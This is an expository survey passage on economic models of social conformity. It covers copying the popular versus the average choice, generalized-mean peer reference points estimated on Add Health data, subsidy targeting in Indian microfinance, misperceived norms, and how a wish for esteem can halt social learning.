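Most of the models so far assume that people measure their distance from the average choice and know what that average is. Both assumptions could be wrong. A worker might follow the most common hours in her office instead of the average, or she might misjudge what her colleagues think of someone who goes home early.

### The average or the popular choice

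Suppose a new worker has five colleagues, who work 4, 4.5, 5, 9 and 10 hours. Their average is 6.5 hours, which none of them works. Heinrich Mora, Denton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity to continuous and discrete ordinal traits*, propose that a conformist would tend to copy one of the three colleagues with similar hours instead of the average.

A choice counts as more popular when its distances from the choices nearest to it add up to a lower total. The table uses the two nearest choices.

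| Colleague's hours | Total distance from the two nearest | Chance that a random copier chooses them | Chance that a conformist chooses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 20% | 25% |
| 4.5 | 1 | 20% | 27% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 20% | 25% |
| 9 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 10 | 6 | 20% | 11% |

The rule starts with equal chances, then moves some probability from the choices with above-average totals to the others. The most isolated choice loses the most, and the most crowded one gains the most. A parameter for the strength of conformity sets the total moved, here 16 percentage points. The worker then copies the chosen colleague's hours with a small random error.

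This is a rule for copying, with no private utility or conformity loss. A loss that is concave in the distance to each other person could produce similar behaviour, because it makes halfway positions unattractive.

The choice of rule matters most when a group is split. Suppose 60% of a large office works eight hours and the rest work four. If everyone moves to the average, they all work 6.4 hours, which nobody did at first. If each instead looks at five random colleagues and follows the popularity rule without copying errors, the share working eight hours rises to 65%, then 71%, then 80%, and continues towards 100%. (These calculations are not in the paper.) The popularity rule therefore turns a modest majority into a norm, as in the model of two shifts.

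Heinrich Mora and colleagues also simulated 10,000 people over 100 generations, with errors in copying. When choices could vary continuously, even strong conformists never all made exactly the same choice, whereas Smaldino and Epstein's conformists did. The copying errors explain part of this difference. On an index from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when everyone is at one of two extremes, the conformists scored between 0.025 and 0.044 when their typical error was a twentieth of the scale. A group whose members averaged five people's choices with the same errors would score about 0.013, and people who copied at random scored 0.31. Conformity to popular choices preserves more variety than averaging does, but still removes most of it.

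The published version, *Conformity to continuous and discrete ordered traits* (2025), focuses more on where groups end up, which need not be near their original average. For some choices, the two rules will rarely give different results. The Santa Fe Institute's *New study offers insights into how populations conform* (2025) suggests that the average works well for working hours and portion sizes, where the most popular choices may be near it, but badly for a population split between the far left and the far right.

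### How people use other people's estimates

In *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026) tested the popularity rule on data from two online experiments by Almaatouq and colleagues. About 1,400 participants estimated the correlation in a series of scatter plots, from 0 to 1. Most could then look at up to three other people's estimates and revise their own.

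One participant first guessed 0.63, saw guesses of 0.14, 0.30 and 0.58, and settled on 0.45. An average that gives the participant's own guess twice as much weight as each of the others predicts 0.46. Another participant first guessed 0.14, saw 0.05, 0.35 and 0.75, and settled on 0.10. The same average would have raised that guess to 0.29, but the participant lowered it, towards the closest of the other three.

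Averaging normally predicts a single number, so Denton and colleagues allowed for errors around it and calculated the probability each rule gave to every possible answer. They fitted the rules to the odd-numbered rounds and tested them on nearly 10,000 answers from the even-numbered ones. On their preferred measure, the summed log-likelihood, the popularity rule did significantly better than averaging in all five versions of the experiment where participants could see other people's guesses.

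The advantage is less clear for a typical answer. When Denton and colleagues compared median likelihoods instead, the results were mixed unless they left out participants who tended to revise their guesses very little. The two examples suggest why the measure matters. With the same settings, averaging made the first participant's answer about 13 times as likely as the popularity rule did, but the popularity rule made the second participant's answer more than 5,000 times as likely as averaging did. Adding up logarithms heavily penalizes a rule for giving a very low probability to an answer that someone actually gave, while the median does not depend on how bad the worst predictions are.

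The popularity rule can also fit the choices of people who don't care about popularity. It predicts that a participant will end up close to one of the guesses she has seen, including her own, so it fits well whenever someone keeps her own guess or trusts one partner. The best evidence that popularity itself mattered is that the estimated strength of conformity was positive in all five versions under the preferred measure. But the task had a right answer, so participants may have joined a cluster because they thought it was more likely to be correct, rather than to fit in.

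Denton and colleagues ran simulations to see whether the difference between the rules would matter over time. In one, a group of 100 people started with half near each end of the scale. Averaging soon brought them close together. Under the popularity rule they stayed further apart, and the group's average often moved well away from the middle sooner than under averaging. In another simulation, the correct answer was 0.9 and people could replace partners who were more wrong than they were. The group's average ended up further from the correct answer under the popularity rule, and Denton and colleagues could not fully explain why.

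### From the lowest friend to the highest

Someone may also pay more attention to certain friends because of what they do. A student might compare herself with the friend who studies most, or take the one who studies least as permission to stop. Boucher, Rendall and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a General Theory of Peer Effects*, allow for both possibilities with a single formula:

reference point = (average of yᵖ)^(1/p)

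Here y is a friend's choice and p determines which friends count most. When p is 1, the reference point is the ordinary average, as in the linear local-average model. If a student's three friends study for 30, 60 and 120 minutes, that average is 70 minutes.

| p | Reference point (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Very negative | 30 |
| −1 | 51 |
| 0.4 | 64 |
| 1 | 70 |
| 3.9 | 92 |
| Very large | 120 |

The best reply is still a weighted sum of the student's ideal and the reference point, and there is still only one equilibrium if the total weight on friends is positive but below one.

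Boucher and colleagues estimated p for ten activities, using Add Health survey data on more than 70,000 students in 134 American schools. They compared the students who named no friends, about one in seven, with the rest. This let them separate conformity from spillovers, in which friends' effort makes a student's own effort more worthwhile.

| Activity | Weight on friends from conformity (λ) | Weight on friends from spillovers | p |
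|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.7 |
| Drinking | 0.64 | −0.05 | 0.4 |
| Risky behaviour | 0.50 | −0.16 | 0.8 |
| Study effort | 0.34 | 0.02 | 3.9 |
| Social clubs | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| Fighting | 0.12 | −0.08 | 73.5 |
| Trouble at school | 0.11 | 0.19 | −386 |
| Grades | 0.06 | 0.32 | 372 |
| Self-esteem | 0.01 | 0.28 | 22.3 |
| Exercise | 0.01 | 0.21 | 8.1 |

(The paper's text says that students follow the friends who fight least, but an estimate of 73.5 means that they follow those who fight most.)

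Boucher and colleagues conclude that the average is often the wrong reference point, and they could reject it statistically for every activity except risky behaviour. But the results in the table are less damaging to models of conformity than that suggests. The most extreme values of p are for activities where conformity has little weight. Of the five activities where it has the most weight, all but study effort have a p between 0.4 and 1.4, which in the example would put the reference point within about six minutes of the average.

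Some of these estimates change a lot with the sample and model. When Boucher and colleagues left out the friendless students and stopped separating the two motives, p for smoking became 0.95, almost exactly the average, and p for drinking rose from 0.4 to 4.3, with a wide margin of error. They also assume that students didn't choose their friends for unobserved reasons that affect these activities, which they acknowledge is a limitation.

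The formula also has a more basic restriction, because influence can only rise, fall or stay constant from the friend who studies least to the one who studies most. The friends in the middle can therefore never have the most influence. *Quantile Peer Effect Models* removes this restriction by giving a person a separate conformity loss for each of several points in her friends' distribution, such as the lowest, the median and the highest. If the friend who studies for 120 minutes starts studying for 180, the average rises by 20 minutes but the median stays at 60, so a student who follows the median would not respond.

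The model can also combine several of these points, each with its own weight. In the Add Health data, where students can name up to ten friends, three or four points are enough to describe their influence, while a separate effect for every friend's rank would require 55 parameters. For grades, clubs, smoking, drinking, risky behaviour and exercise, influence does not steadily rise or fall from the lowest friends to the highest. The paper connects this pattern with the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of social comparison, which suggests that people may do better to match moderate peers than outliers. The pattern also means that a p close to 1 doesn't prove that students follow the average, because the first formula could miss a special role for friends in the middle.

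### Who should get the subsidy?

The reference point people follow determines whose behaviour is worth changing. In the study example, if the student follows the average, an extra minute of study by any of her three friends raises the reference point by 20 seconds. If p is 3.9, an extra minute raises it by 43 seconds when it comes from the hardest-working friend and by less than one second when it comes from the least hard-working.

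Boucher and colleagues calculated the subsidies that would lead to the first-best outcome. For grades, a planner who wrongly assumed that students follow the average would spread the money fairly evenly. With the estimated p of 372, many students should get nothing because they are nobody's highest-achieving friend, while a few should get very large subsidies because they are the best student in a circle of weak ones.

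*When the Norm is Wrong* (Chadha, 2026) extends the formula to yes-or-no choices and applies it to Indian villages where households could take out small loans (microfinance). Each household responds to how likely it thinks its neighbours are to borrow. Suppose three neighbours have a 10%, 10% and 70% chance of borrowing. A subsidy that raises one of the low chances to 20% increases the average from 30% to 33%, but has no effect on a household that follows the neighbour most likely to borrow.

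The data favoured a reference point close to the most likely neighbour over the average, with a p-value of 0.03. This p-value is a measure of statistical evidence and is unrelated to the p in the formula. The model that assumed people follow the average estimated spillovers more than three times as large as the more flexible model did. It also estimated conformity to be about a quarter smaller, although the margins of error for conformity overlapped.

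Chadha then asked which households a planner with a fixed budget should subsidize to increase borrowing the most. The two models chose almost entirely different households. Village leaders made up 62% of the households chosen only by the flexible model, compared with 12% of those chosen only by the averaging model. In one village of 298 households, the flexible model split the whole budget among four households, while the averaging model split it between two others.

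These leaders were also the first people to hear about the loans, so households that seemed to be matching the neighbour most likely to borrow may have borrowed because a leader told them about the scheme. The reference point also seemed to vary between villages. When Chadha divided the villages by how many households owned beds, people in richer villages seemed to follow the neighbours most likely to borrow, while people in poorer villages seemed to follow those least likely to. Chadha suggests that a loan is riskier for a poor household, which may want to see many neighbours borrow first. But the pattern changed with the measure of wealth, so a planner would need better evidence before relying on it.

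### When people misjudge what others think

People can often see what others do but not what they would prefer to do. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott studied young married men in Saudi Arabia, where husbands usually had the final say over whether their wives worked. The researchers privately asked the men whether women should be able to work outside the home, then asked them to guess how the other men in their session had answered. The great majority said yes, but most underestimated how many of the others had said the same.

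The researchers told a randomly chosen group of the men how much support there really was. These men were more likely than the rest to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. Orzach puts the increase at 36%. The men did not learn anything about the pay or quality of the jobs, so their mistaken beliefs about each other seem to have held some of them back. However, a man who learned that most others approved might also have decided that they had good reasons, which would be learning rather than conformity.

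In another example, American students tend to overestimate how much their classmates like drinking. Orzach describes an experiment by Schroeder and Prentice in which students who learned what their classmates really thought later drank about 40% less than students who were told only about health risks.

Akerlof's absolute conformity loss can explain why such mistakes last. In the office stuck at eight hours, each worker could reasonably conclude that her colleagues are content with eight hours, and she would see nothing to suggest otherwise. Under a quadratic loss, hours would gradually rise towards everyone's ideal of ten, and the mistake would disappear.

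### How conformity can stop people learning

Orzach shows that mistakes can also last when all the losses are quadratic, if people care about what others think their tastes are. In this model, people decide one after another how much to drink, and each can see what everyone before her chose. Nobody knows for certain how safe drinking is or how much the group likes it on average. Each person has some private information about safety and knows her own taste. Leaving out a factor that lets the importance of safety vary, she wants to minimize

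(x − f − v)² + K(b − m)²

where x is how much she drinks, f is how safe drinking is, v is her own taste, m is the group's average taste and b is the taste that others attribute to her. K is the weight she puts on esteem.

Suppose first that everyone knows f and m, and set both to zero. If observers multiply her choice by some number B to guess her taste, her best choice is v/(1 + KB²). Their guess is correct only if

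B = 1 + KB²

This equation has a solution only when K is at most 1/4. She then chooses

x = v(1 + √(1 − 4K))/2

With K at 0.16, she moves a fifth of the way from her own taste to the average, and with K at 0.25 she moves halfway. If K is any higher, everyone makes the same choice, because when choices are already close together, moving to the average requires only a small sacrifice and completely hides an unusual taste.

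When people are unsure how safe alcohol is, they have an excuse to drink more or less than others. A student who drinks little may dislike alcohol, or she may have heard something worrying about it. If differences in information and taste contribute equally to the variation in drinking, observers should attribute only half of a student's departure from the average to taste. People can therefore act on what they know without much damage to their reputation, and observers learn from their choices.

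As the group learns, private information becomes a weaker excuse for an unusual choice. People rely less on their own information about safety because they have already learned so much from earlier choices. If private information now causes only a tenth of the variation in choices, observers will attribute nine tenths of an unusual choice to taste. The pressure to conform therefore grows, even though K has not changed. Orzach proves that if K is above 1/4, everybody makes the same choice from some point on. Their choices then reveal nothing, so any remaining mistakes about safety or the group's tastes are permanent. If K is 1/4 or less, people eventually learn the truth about both.

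This failure depends on the wish for esteem. Orzach notes that if people only wanted their choices to be close to other people's, they would learn efficiently however strong that wish was. Someone with an ordinary quadratic conformity loss moves only part of the way toward the average, so her choice always reveals something about what she knows and likes.

### Which mistake to correct

Orzach finds that once everyone is making the same choice, correcting people's beliefs about each other's tastes is usually better than correcting their beliefs about safety. A public lecture on the risks of drinking makes people rely even less on their private information. Observers then have more reason to attribute unusual behaviour to taste, which increases the pressure to conform. Public information about the group's tastes can reduce this pressure enough for people to start acting differently, especially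 if they are much less sure about safety than about each other's tastes.

Orzach proves this result only for groups whose beliefs about safety and tastes are unrelated. Even then, neither kind of information can keep people learning permanently when K is above the threshold. Telling one person in private changes nothing, because the others would not know that she had a new reason to behave differently.

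A lecture might still change how much everyone drinks, but people may partly undo its effect. Suppose they all remember someone who drank heavily early on, and took this as a sign that drinking was fairly safe and that people liked it. If they then learn that drinking is dangerous, they will conclude that the heavy drinker must have liked alcohol even more than they thought, and so raise their estimate of how much the group likes drinking.

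The more unsure people are about the group's average taste, the more of the lecture's effect this removes. Suppose the early drinker's choice depended equally on taste and private information, and the errors in that information vary as much as individual tastes do. If uncertainty about the group's average taste has the same variance, people change their drinking by two thirds as much as the news about safety alone would justify. If it has eight times that variance, they change it by a fifth as much. If the early drinker's choice depended more on information than on taste, the lecture can change people's drinking in the opposite direction from the one the news justifies.

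The experiments on alcohol and on women's work fit Orzach's advice, but they do not test how people came to be mistaken. Correcting beliefs about others would also change behaviour in a much simpler model, where people want to do what they think others approve of. Researchers could test Orzach's explanation by checking whether people judge the same unusual choice more harshly as the facts become better known, which is its most distinctive prediction.

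### Conformity as a remedy for misjudging oneself

People can also be wrong about their own ideal. *Misspecified beliefs and the evolution of peer pressure* examines whether a taste for conformity could survive because it corrects such mistakes. In its model, other people's choices don't affect how well a person actually does. Someone who knows her ideal therefore does best by ignoring those choices, but someone who misjudges it may do better by moving towards them.

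Suppose a worker would do best with ten hours but believes that five is right for her, while her colleagues average eleven. If she puts a weight λ on their average, she works

(1 − λ) · 5 + λ · 11

which is ten hours when λ is 5/6. In general, the best weight is

λ = (believed ideal − true ideal) / (believed ideal − others' average)

Conformity can fully correct her mistake only if her true ideal lies between what she believes it is and what the others do. If her colleagues averaged eight hours, even complete conformity would leave her two hours short.

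In the paper's model, people with the same mistaken belief differ in how much they conform, and those who do better become more common. If some weight exactly corrects the mistake, nobody with a slightly different weight does better, so that level of conformity lasts. The best weight is higher for people who mix more with others like themselves, provided that everyone ends up at her true ideal. In the example, if the worker's colleagues averaged ten and a half hours because more of them were like her, the best λ would rise from 5/6 to 10/11.

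The worker may never discover her mistake, because she already works the hours that are best for her and so sees no disappointing results. In Orzach's model, lasting mistakes also lead to bad choices, but here they are harmless. She would pay to find out what her colleagues do. By her own reckoning, this information is worth the square of her error, or 25 units in the example. According to the paper, a company with access to it could charge her for it.

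The argument depends on her never experimenting. If she tried working five hours for a week, she would find that it suited her badly and might correct her belief, after which she would have no reason to conform. The best weight on conformity also depends on the size of her mistake and on who her colleagues are, so a taste for conformity that improved her choices in one office could worsen them in the next. The explanation is therefore most plausible for decisions people make rarely and cannot easily reverse, such as how long to stay in education.
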